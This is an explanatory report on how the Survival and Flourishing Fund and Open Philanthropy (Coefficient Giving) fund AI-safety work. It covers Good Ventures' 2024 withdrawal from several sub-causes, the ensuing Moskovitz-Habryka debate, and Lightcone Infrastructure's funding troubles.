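# The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawals

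## The two funders and how each decides what to support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy recommend grants to wealthy donors, who make the final decisions. Together they have directed much of the nonprofit money for work on risks from advanced AI. SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

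Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the field's grantmakers. Open Philanthropy's staff study a field, look for promising work and recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. So when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in June 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff could still value the work in those areas, but they needed another donor to fund it.

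Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at about 70. A program officer investigates a possible grantee and writes the case for a grant. More senior staff then review the case and can reduce the grant or reject it before Good Ventures considers it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has a staff of about eight, describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it organizes applications and evaluations so that donors can decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn had funded. For each round, SFF recruits outsiders, whom it calls recommenders, to judge the applications. Other donors have sometimes joined Tallinn, including the Future of Life Institute in 2023, but he was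 the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025.

### From application to grant

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". An organization starts by filling in one application form, which also serves as a request for a speculation grant. About 40 people, called speculators, have budgets from SFF to make these quick grants, and a speculator can approve one within a week of the request. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* put their combined budgets at about $20 million in February 2025, all of it from Tallinn. A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round, since it guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one, according to SFF. A recommender can let in an application without one, though this is rare.

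The early money counts toward the amount the round later recommends. In 2024, a speculator gave the AI Futures Project $190,000 and the round recommended $505,000, so the organization received a further $315,000. If the round recommends less than the speculator gave, the organization keeps all the early money. A philosophy lab at the Australian National University received $480,000 in early money in 2024, although the round recommended only $32,000.

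Such misjudgments leave speculators with smaller future budgets than they would otherwise have. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 grants $50,000 to an institute. By the recommenders' later valuations, the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent at the round's best rate. Tallinn has set aside enough money to credit speculators with three times the value of their grants, so she gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to give. A speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has a reason to guess what the recommenders will like.

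In the main round, each recommender specifies how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, given how much the applicant already has. In a 2021 round, recommenders did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. The software then gives each recommender a virtual budget and cycles through the group. On each recommender's turn, it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. As an applicant receives money, its next dollar becomes less valuable, so the recommender's later turns fund other applicants. The recommenders meet several times to discuss their disagreements, and they revise their numbers until the last meeting.

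Many recommenders know the applicants personally, and some work for them. They declare these conflicts of interest at the start. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't value it, so none of that recommender's share can go to that applicant. The same rule covers speculation grants, so if a speculator also serves as a recommender, the software discards that person's valuations when it scores the grant.

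Tallinn, as the funder, evaluates the recommenders in the same way that they evaluate applicants. He states how much he values each further dollar that a given recommender directs, and the software divides his money among them accordingly. In the 2021 round, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much as the least influential. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), he can also make grants that the process did not endorse. He did so in 2023, when he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The recommendation from that round was $223,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A round takes six to eight months.

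### Why one enthusiast is enough

An applicant does not need broad support, because the software allocates each recommender's share to that person's own favorites. Suppose three recommenders have $1 million each to direct. If one of them ranks a project first and thinks it could use $300,000, the project gets $300,000 even if the other two would give it nothing. A committee that averaged the three opinions, or took a vote, might well have turned it down. SFF intends this, and warns in its announcements that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

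The 2025 results show how far the average valuation and a single panel's recommendations can diverge. SFF now includes an artificial participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocates part of the money by the average of everyone's valuations. It accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, received none of this portion but was still recommended for $1,607,000. Of that, $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, a panel of three recommenders especially concerned with concentrated power. The published figures are broken down only by panel, so they don't show how many of the three strongly backed MIRI. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got most of its recommendation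 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, $676,000 of $919,000.

The MIRI grant also shows how recusal works. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track panel that year, and the rule barred him from funding his own institute. The Main Track contributed $46,000. An applicant loses the support of the people who know it best when they are recused, but because the panel doesn't decide by vote, someone else can make up the loss.

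At SFF, objections carry less weight than enthusiasm. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and marked the grant with two asterisks. At Open Philanthropy, a skeptical reviewer could have stopped such a grant. A program officer there has to persuade each person further up, so a project that one colleague loves and two others distrust has a poor chance of funding. SFF's approach is less likely to leave a good but unpopular project with nothing, but more likely to fund something most of the recommenders think worthless. Which approach is better depends on which of these mistakes a donor fears more.

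Since 2025 SFF has given part of its money as matching pledges, in which the funder promises to match what an organization raises from others at a set rate, up to a limit. With a one-to-one pledge of $500,000, an organization that raises $300,000 elsewhere gets $300,000 from SFF. Applicants who agree to such terms get a higher valuation in the software, because the pledge draws in outside money. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, including the entire amount for MIRI.

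### Splitting a bill

When two donors both want to support a project, each would prefer that the other paid. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) sets out a rule under which donors share the cost of whatever they both want to fund in proportion to their total budgets, and a donor who wants to fund more pays the rest alone. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, and Lightcone Commons is its new platform for donors, built on software that his team helped develop for SFF.

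Suppose donor A has a budget of $10 million and would support a project up to a total of $100,000, while donor B has $5 million and would support it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays about $66,700 and B about $33,300. B then covers the remaining $50,000, for a total of about $83,300. B pays more despite having the smaller budget because B wants the project to be larger.

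If A leaves in the same example, the project still gets $150,000, but B pays all of it and has $66,700 less for projects further down its list. If B leaves instead, the project gets only $100,000. A also has a motive to claim not to care about the project, since A would save $66,700 and the project would lose nothing. The rule works only if donors report their preferences honestly. Lightcone Commons lets every donor respond when another changes an allocation, which should make this kind of free riding harder.

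It is not clear whether SFF used this rule in its 2026 round, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. SFF lists what each man gave to each organization, but not how it decided each man's share. We can't infer the rule from the amounts, because any pair of payments fits it for some pair of limits.

### Scale

SFF's yearly totals depend on what is counted. The total of the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* fell sharply in 2024, the year of Good Ventures' withdrawal. But SFF's homepage showed a rise that year, according to a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

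| Year | Sum of announced rounds | Total on SFF's homepage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $35 million |

Two items seem to explain the gap. The announced total for 2023 includes $9.62 million distributed through Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Lightcone Infrastructure ran with Tallinn as its largest funder. Without that money, the rounds come to $32.7 million, which matches the homepage. In 2024 SFF added an Initiative Committee, a small group including Tallinn that picks grantees without taking applications. Its listed grants for the year add up to about $16.6 million, including $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. With the committee's grants included, the 2024 total is $40.6 million, close to the homepage figure.

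So SFF as a whole moved more money in 2024 than in 2023, but the part that organizations could apply for shrank. An organization that had just lost Good Ventures' support could do little to attract the Initiative Committee's attention. Neither count covers all of Tallinn's giving. For instance, he has offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other donors match it.

Coefficient Giving is much larger than SFF. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, lists about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $35 million from SFF. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a lower figure of about $29 million for SFF's AI recommendations that year, which would make Coefficient Giving's spending nearly fourteen times as large. The bulletin projects that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion in 2026. SFF's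 main round in 2026 came to $63.64 million, part of it from Moskovitz.

### What a second funder adds

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, has argued that when one donor supplies most of a field's money but stays out of part of it, the organizations in that part have to compete for the small remainder. Good projects there are left underfunded when they would easily have found money elsewhere in the field, so another donor can do more good per dollar there than in the areas the large funder supports. The argument holds only where the large funder stayed away for reasons other than the quality of the work. If its staff had looked closely and found the projects weak, other donors would have reason to be wary of them too.

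SFF is well placed to fill some of these gaps. Its grants are smaller, averaging about $390,000 in 2025 compared with $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, based on the bulletin's figures. SFF's 2024 round included grants of $27,000 and $31,000, and a long staff investigation would be hard to justify for sums that small. Speculation grants let SFF act within weeks when an organization cannot wait for a round. Because the recommenders change between rounds, an applicant who fails to convince one group can try another the next year.

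The judges are less independent of each other than this turnover suggests. The public list of speculators includes Soares, Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and all three belong to organizations that SFF funds. Recusal keeps them from funding their own organizations, but it doesn't correct for their shared outlook, and an applicant outside their circle may not interest any of the 40 speculators.

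The more serious weakness is that so few people supply the money. Tallinn funded every grant in SFF's 2025 round, as well as the speculators' budgets. SFF designed its matching pledges partly to attract other donors, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn would pay for, which SFF hoped others would fund. Coefficient Giving is also looking for more donors, but Moskovitz and Tuna still provide most of its funds. If they or Tallinn lose interest in a kind of work, the recommenders and program officers who favor it have few other donors to ask.

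## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal and the dispute over its reasons

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", meaning parts of its focus areas. Together they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole program closed. Good Ventures also stopped expanding into new causes "in the near term by default", though it still planned to give more in its existing areas. It had already told the affected grantees, and it apologized to them and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

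Good Ventures said it withdrew because its leaders didn't have enough attention for all the areas it funded. It had added many areas quickly while trying to raise its giving, and each one took up their time. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they felt "more bought in". The foundation said it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff. It acknowledged that it was very likely leaving good opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

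The withdrawal was a small change for Good Ventures, though the money involved could still be most of the funding in a small field. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure later estimated that the foundation granted about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team in *lukeprog's quick takes*. On that figure, the areas Good Ventures left had together received less than $30 million a year, across all causes from animal welfare to AI.

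### The areas it left

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes, as Tremlett (2024) noted five months later in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Most of such a list can be reconstructed from statements by staff, grantees and Moskovitz.

The best-documented case is digital minds, meaning AI systems or other artificial minds that might have interests of their own and deserve moral consideration. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He named digital minds as an area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. This was more a refusal to expand than a cut. However, in reply to Tremlett's question, a representative of the research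 group Rethink Priorities said they thought the group had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, though they called that estimate speculative.

Good Ventures' exit from funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals is about as certain, because grantees reported it. According to the same answer, Good Ventures had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. Wild Animal Initiative, another nonprofit, also publicly described losing its funding. The overall budget for farm animal welfare did not shrink, Berger wrote, so any money freed there went to other strategies for farm animals, not to AI.

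Good Ventures clearly stopped funding rationality community building, but the boundaries of the exclusion are uncertain. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a 2024 fundraising appeal in which Habryka, a grantee, wrote that Open Philanthropy could not make grants through Good Ventures to projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even if it was only a fraction of an organization's work. Habryka called the exact lines confusing and still unsettled. Moskovitz had already written, in the thread under Berger's post, that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community.

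It is less clear whether the withdrawal covered right-of-center AI policy. In a comment he labeled as speculation, Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work "even slightly right of center" because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. When another user reposted the comment under Tremlett's question, Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied only that the claim was false. Other commenters offered counterexamples, none concerning AI, such as grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and a 2021 criminal justice grant to a center at the American Conservative Union.

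Muehlhauser gave a clearer answer around the end of 2024. Writing as lukeprog, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they were far from what Habryka had described. He said his team regularly recommended right-of-center work to other donors. It had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such projects but had found few that were good enough. On this account, Habryka was right that an exclusion existed but overstated its breadth. It is unclear whether Good Ventures adopted the exclusion as part of the June decision.

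In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of recommendations in macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about humanity's long-term future. This suggests that Good Ventures had earlier limited what it would consider in that area. One forum commenter also listed gene editing as an affected area, without giving a source.

Habryka published a much longer list of people and groups that he thought could not get Open Philanthropy's money, including MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on long-term risks. The list isn't a reliable guide to what Good Ventures withdrew from in June 2024, because he called some entries his best guess and attributed one to a conflict of interest among Open Philanthropy's staff.

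### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the thread under Berger's post. He said he generally believed that the excluded areas were valuable in expectation, but that funding them brought burdens besides the expense, and he was no longer willing to bear them for work he had doubts about.

Moskovitz also said that he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He continued with national political work, despite worrying about retribution, because he had conviction about it.

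Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money funded, and he did not want to keep discovering that it had given a platform to someone he loathed. Habryka thought this burden was partly self-imposed. He argued that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without having to defend each purchase, and that Moskovitz could treat his grants the same way.

Moskovitz's experience had been different. In 2019 he and Tuna made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. A public statement helped only a little. He had also proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so he would not have to answer for its choices, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for those grants too.

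He had left the judgment to Open Philanthropy for years, but he had disagreed with the results too often to continue. He and his colleagues first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but he found that his initial impression of a grant was a poor predictor of whether he would later regret it. He couldn't know every grantee personally, and he wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough, so the remaining option was broad exclusions.

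Finally, he wanted more funders to share the decisions and the costs. He had seen the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor to effective altruist causes, as a start. After FTX collapsed in 2022, he saw the movement becoming less attractive to other donors, and he thought this was connected to the movement's spread into areas he found hard to support.

Many commenters summed this up as "PR risk", and Moskovitz objected. The misunderstanding began with one of his own replies. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna cared about their public reputation, or about "weird" work that might burden them in other ways. Moskovitz called this basically right, but withdrew the remark when readers took him to mean reputation alone. He said his concerns also included energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital".

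Reputation seems to have been one reason for the withdrawal. Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He denied that this example was about reputation, but it concerns how the public sees the field. Work on insects was different, because he was not convinced by the case for it. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that Good Ventures kept, which would make these cuts a strange way to avoid criticism. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would remain but thought that less was still better.

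He accepted that the decision might do harm overall. He would rather "leave potential value on the table" than stay responsible for the rationality community, even if its work had positive expected value. Grantees could not change his mind with better evidence of impact, because he had not based the decision on a low estimate of impact.

### Habryka's objections

Habryka had a stake in the dispute because Lightcone was one of the organizations that lost its funding. But most of his argument was about how the policy would affect the wider field.

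Habryka's first argument was that Good Ventures had described its withdrawal misleadingly. A funder that wanted fewer priorities, he argued, would have dropped whole subjects, but Good Ventures kept AI safety and refused money to people who worked on it in certain ways or had the wrong associations. He called this a blacklist and asked that Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

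Moskovitz replied that he did not have the time to make that judgment and had come to distrust the judgments of others. He conceded that he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of the areas that were causing problems. Habryka found this a reasonable summary, though he thought the announcement should have been clearer about it. By the end they largely agreed on what the policy was but still disagreed about whether a donor's limited time could justify it.

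Habryka also feared that the policy would discourage open inquiry. Researchers who study digital minds are often motivated by their views about how AI will develop, and their findings could affect how people should try to control AI systems. He argued that if a funder rules out some conclusions in advance, researchers who depend on it will learn to avoid them. He wanted funders to judge people by their consistency, their predictions and their track record.

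Members of the rationality community value "decoupling", which means judging a claim separately from its social associations and from the other views of whoever makes it. Moskovitz said he shared this ideal but not the way the community practiced it. He thought it had become a purity test that brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something unpopular. Habryka answered that the community was very selective about whom it respected, and that refusing to dismiss a person's work on one topic because of their opinions on another was not the same as welcoming them.

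Moskovitz did not dispute the chilling effect. He trusted Habryka's account of how people at and around Open Philanthropy felt, and noted that many staff agreed with Habryka. He said he had not intended the effect and promised to try to reduce it. But he declined to explain particular decisions, on the grounds that critics would use any details against him, so grantees who didn't know where the limits were still had reason to be overly cautious.

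Habryka also objected that the kinds of work Good Ventures excluded had helped to attract other donors, namely Tallinn and two cryptocurrency founders, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. His examples of such work included MIRI, LessWrong, research on wild animal suffering and the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford. If this work shrank, he said, fewer such donors would appear and Good Ventures would have fewer partners.

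Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. He thought a different approach might have attracted a much larger coalition. This only partly answers Habryka, whose main claim was that the work attracted the donors, whoever had paid for it. Neither man offered much evidence. So much of Tallinn's later giving goes to organizations of this kind that it fits Habryka's account, but it can't show how many other donors the same organizations put off.

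### Finding other funders

Moskovitz proposed that the rationality community find funders who believed more sincerely in its way of doing things. He expected this to make the community more coherent and robust, and to free the rest of effective altruism from having to answer for it. Several people in the thread who regretted the cuts still thought it reasonable for him not to fund things he disliked.

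One commenter doubted that spreading the responsibility among more donors would lower the risks. A large, cautious funder can withhold money from projects that might damage the whole movement, but a group of smaller donors may include someone less careful. FTX's donors had paid for work that later embarrassed people who had nothing to do with it. Moskovitz replied that spreading the responsibility reduces some of the risks some of the time.

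The plan also depends on such funders existing. By November 2024, the Navigation Fund had agreed to fill Wild Animal Initiative's funding gap and to support Rethink Priorities' work on insects, both through 2026. According to the answer to Tremlett, Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had raised some money for digital sentience work but had no long-term commitments.

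Some people thought that grantees had been given too little time to find replacement funding. One commenter compared the withdrawal to a mass layoff, for which American law requires extra notice because many people in the same place start looking for work at once. Similarly, when a dominant funder leaves a field, its former grantees all approach the same few donors. Berger apologized for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it. Neither he nor Good Ventures gave a public timetable for the exits.

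### Whether the decision constrained Open Philanthropy

According to Habryka, Good Ventures used to approve nearly every grant Open Philanthropy recommended. That changed in 2024. Berger warned that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. The change also affected grants outside any listed areas, because staff had to guess which of them might cause trouble.

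A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger answered that program staff had never been able to decide alone, and that he and they would now face "somewhat more constraints". He confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy's view of the costs and benefits. Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would report a huge shift and the loss of a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a matter of judgment. Moskovitz added that the constraint existed only because staff had no other donor to refer these grants to.

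So Open Philanthropy's chief executive agreed that the decision would stop some grants his staff wanted to make. It is harder to tell whether it also changed what they wanted. Habryka argued that it would, because Open Philanthropy has to stay on good terms with Good Ventures and repeated disagreement would strain the relationship. Its staff would therefore tend to misjudge work on which Good Ventures had strong opinions. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), he told Telleen-Lawton and Van Nostrand that the staff also had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously low-risk. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided.

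Muehlhauser's account gives some reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy's staff had absorbed Good Ventures' reluctance, at least in AI policy. His team kept looking for right-of-center projects and took them to other donors. Writing as lukeprog, he also rejected Habryka's claim that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Habryka held to the figure overall but allowed that the share might be much lower in AI governance. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting the distortion Habryka described, because there is no record of grants that nobody proposed.

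Berger later quoted a more general passage from Open Philanthropy's annual review, which said it was "clearly less true than in the past" that the mix of grants reflected what the organization's leaders would recommend without constraints. The review gave a different reason, that Open Philanthropy now worked with several donors who had their own preferences and limits.

### The update of October 2025

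On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support some of this work. It was open to recommendations on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not yet worked out which of its programs should handle them. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, case by case. Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was already directing more money from other donors.

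He did not name the rationality community, farmed invertebrates or wild animals. Good Ventures' return to digital minds after 16 months suggests that it did not mean all of its exclusions to be permanent. The return is weaker evidence about the rationality community, because Moskovitz objected to being responsible for a group of people and its norms. His money next went to Lightcone in 2026, through SFF's round.

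## Lightcone Infrastructure before and after the withdrawal

Lightcone Infrastructure lost Open Philanthropy's support in two steps, the first before Good Ventures' June 2024 announcement. Lightcone is a small Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, the forum at the center of the rationality community, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish technical work on AI safety. It also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that it rents out for conferences and research programs.

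### Open Philanthropy's last grants

After supporting Lightcone in September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants in 2023 totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, a last payment to give it time to find other funders.

Lightcone's largest project outside LessWrong was Lighthaven, a former hotel that it had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million. Open Philanthropy gave no reason on its grant page for ending its support for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. But Open Philanthropy itself recommended ending that support, so Good Ventures' 2024 decision explains only part of what Lightcone lost.

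Open Philanthropy's funding for LessWrong ran out. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants there, explained what happened in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure later reprinted. He said Good Ventures stopped funding the area before his team had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and he wasn't sure what the team would have chosen. Renewal at the old rate would have brought in about $1.3 million a year.

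Rose thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for his team's goal of bringing more people and knowledge into AI safety, and he expected this to continue at least into the medium term. He thought readers who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably count it among their best options for a donation. He said he did not feel he personally owed LessWrong anything and had never felt especially at home with its culture, so his praise is unlikely to come from loyalty.

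Much of his evidence came from two surveys. Open Philanthropy invited people whose work on global catastrophic risks it considered most promising and asked what had influenced their careers. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. For the first survey, staff weighted the answers by how much impact they expected each person's work to have and compared the results with what each program had cost. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Only SPARC, a program run mostly by volunteers, cost less per point, at $9.

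In the 2023 survey, respondents picked the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 125 named 80,000 Hours, 40 named LessWrong (excluding Yudkowsky's writing), and 15 named Lightcone's other work. Habryka divided these counts by each organization's spending and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and didn't think it could show that Lightcone was the best.

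Rose also argued that the surveys reached only people who had ended up doing work that Open Philanthropy admired, so they would miss most of those whom LessWrong had put off or harmed. The staff did ask about negative effects, but Rose doubted that the answers captured them well. Rose added that even if important discussions took place on LessWrong, another site might have hosted them better.

Rose's largest doubt was about what more money would achieve. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the site could be very valuable yet gain little from a larger budget. He guessed that Lightcone's returns fell off three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, though he called this "a very made-up number". In Lightcone's favor, he noted that the staff were overstretched and that careful design can improve online discussion. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other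 projects.

Habryka has often said that Open Philanthropy's staff considered Lightcone highly cost-effective. Rose's comment supports this for LessWrong as it had been, but much less so for Lighthaven or a bigger budget.

### Why SFF could replace only part of the money

SFF had funded LessWrong since its first round in 2019, years before Open Philanthropy's withdrawal. By the end of 2023, SFF had recommended almost $5.8 million for LessWrong and Lightcone through its rounds, most of it from Tallinn. The yearly sums below come from SFF's list of grants and leave out the Initiative Committee's grants and money that Lightcone only passes on to other projects.

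| Year | Recommended in SFF's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $260,000 |
| 2020 | $430,000 |
| 2021 | $1,935,000 |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 |
| 2023 | $2,143,000 |
| 2024 | $513,500 |
| 2025 | $661,000, plus a matching pledge of $650,000 |

SFF's support fell by three quarters in the year of the withdrawal, partly because of a debt left over from FTX. The FTX Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, had been one of Lightcone's three big funders, along with Open Philanthropy and SFF. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone, which settled for $1.7 million, about half of what the Future Fund had given it, and spent roughly another 15% on lawyers, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone's fundraising appeal of late 2024.

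Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided the $1.7 million for the settlement, but they treated most of it as an advance on later donations. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF's process recommended for Lightcone until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. He chose to withhold less than the full $1.7 million because he thought that was fairer.

SFF's Initiative Committee also lists $1.72 million for Lightcone in 2024. The amount and the date suggest that this was the settlement money. If so, the largest sum Lightcone received through SFF that year went to the FTX estate rather than to Lightcone's current work.

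The 2024 round's figure of $513,500 is exactly half of $1,027,000, so SFF probably listed the amount after the deduction. Even the full $1,027,000 would have been less than half of what SFF recommended in 2023.

Recusals also limited how much Lightcone could get from SFF. Habryka estimated that about half of SFF's recommenders have to stay out of decisions on Lightcone, because SFF applies its rules strictly and he and his colleagues are friends with many of the people it recruits. On a panel of six with $1 million each to direct, three could give Lightcone nothing, however highly they rated it. The other three could make up the difference only by giving less to their other favorites. Habryka was comparing this with a panel on which everyone was free to consider Lightcone, not asking SFF to let his friends fund him.

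He roughly calculated that Lightcone would be left with one sixth of its funding. Two of its three big funders from 2022 had gone, and half of the third's money would go to repaying the advance. The calculation treats the three funders as equal and leaves out individual donors. It also includes the loss from FTX's collapse, which had nothing to do with Good Ventures and cost Lightcone about as much as Good Ventures' withdrawal.

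### The fundraisers

Individual donors had started to fill Lightcone's funding gap before Good Ventures withdrew. Habryka published an appeal for money in June 2023, a year before the announcement, according to LessWrong's *lightcone infrastructure* index of posts. That year Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Their combined $2.15 million was slightly more than SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2023. Lightcone still had to cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

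In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. The sum was unusually high because Lightcone owes $1 million in interest on Lighthaven each year and had postponed the 2024 payment to 2025, when another was due. The fundraiser brought in just over $2 million. Lightcone prepared to borrow against a building it owns beside the campus, but in mid-2025 SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker for effective altruist projects, gave it enough to make the late payment without a loan.

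Lightcone's 2025 donations of about $3.1 million almost exactly covered its costs after revenue. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, and $1 million to the late interest. Lighthaven needed only $400,000, because it earned about $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million. It had lost $800,000 the year before. Lighthaven's growing income thus partly replaced the money from Lightcone's former funders.

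Individuals appear to have supplied up to two thirds of the donations (just over $2 million of $3.1 million), though the figure is rough because the fundraiser's running total counted money from any source. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure described itself as funded mainly by non-institutional donors.

That month Lightcone had less than a month's expenses in the bank and opened another fundraiser. It aimed for $3 million and needed about $2 million to carry on as before. With $1.4 million it could survive by mortgaging the building next door, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest. With less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere to preserve LessWrong's content.

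SFF's matching pledge helped somewhat. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match on donations up to $2.6 million, worth up to $650,000. Tallinn's deduction halved the rate to 12.5% and the maximum to $325,000. A $1,000 donation therefore brought in $125 from SFF and paid off $125 of the advance.

If SFF's 2025 figures are the amounts before the deduction, a full match would have nearly cleared the debt:

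| Recommendation | Withheld by Tallinn |
|---|---|
| 2024 round | $513,500 |
| 2025 grant | $330,500 |
| 2025 match, if fully used | $325,000 |
| Total | $1,169,000 |

This would leave about $121,000 of the $1.29 million, which is consistent with Habryka's statement that reaching the target would bring Lightcone "very close" to receiving the full amount SFF recommended.

Lightcone was still running in 2026, when it launched its platform for donors. But donations from individuals are hard to count on from year to year. One person who gave $100,000 in one fundraiser gave nothing in the next because they had doubts about most of Lightcone's newer projects. A couple roughly doubled their gift to $100,000, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies.

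Habryka said he strongly regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy, and he did not want to repeat the mistake with another group. Employees of leading AI companies might soon have a great deal of money to give, but he wanted them to supply no more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding. He feared they could pressure Lightcone if they all threatened to stop giving at once.

### Who should pay for grantmaking software

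Lightcone has found its work on tools for donors, such as the S-process software, harder to fund than LessWrong. In June 2023 it launched Lightspeed Grants and announced a planned budget of $5 million.

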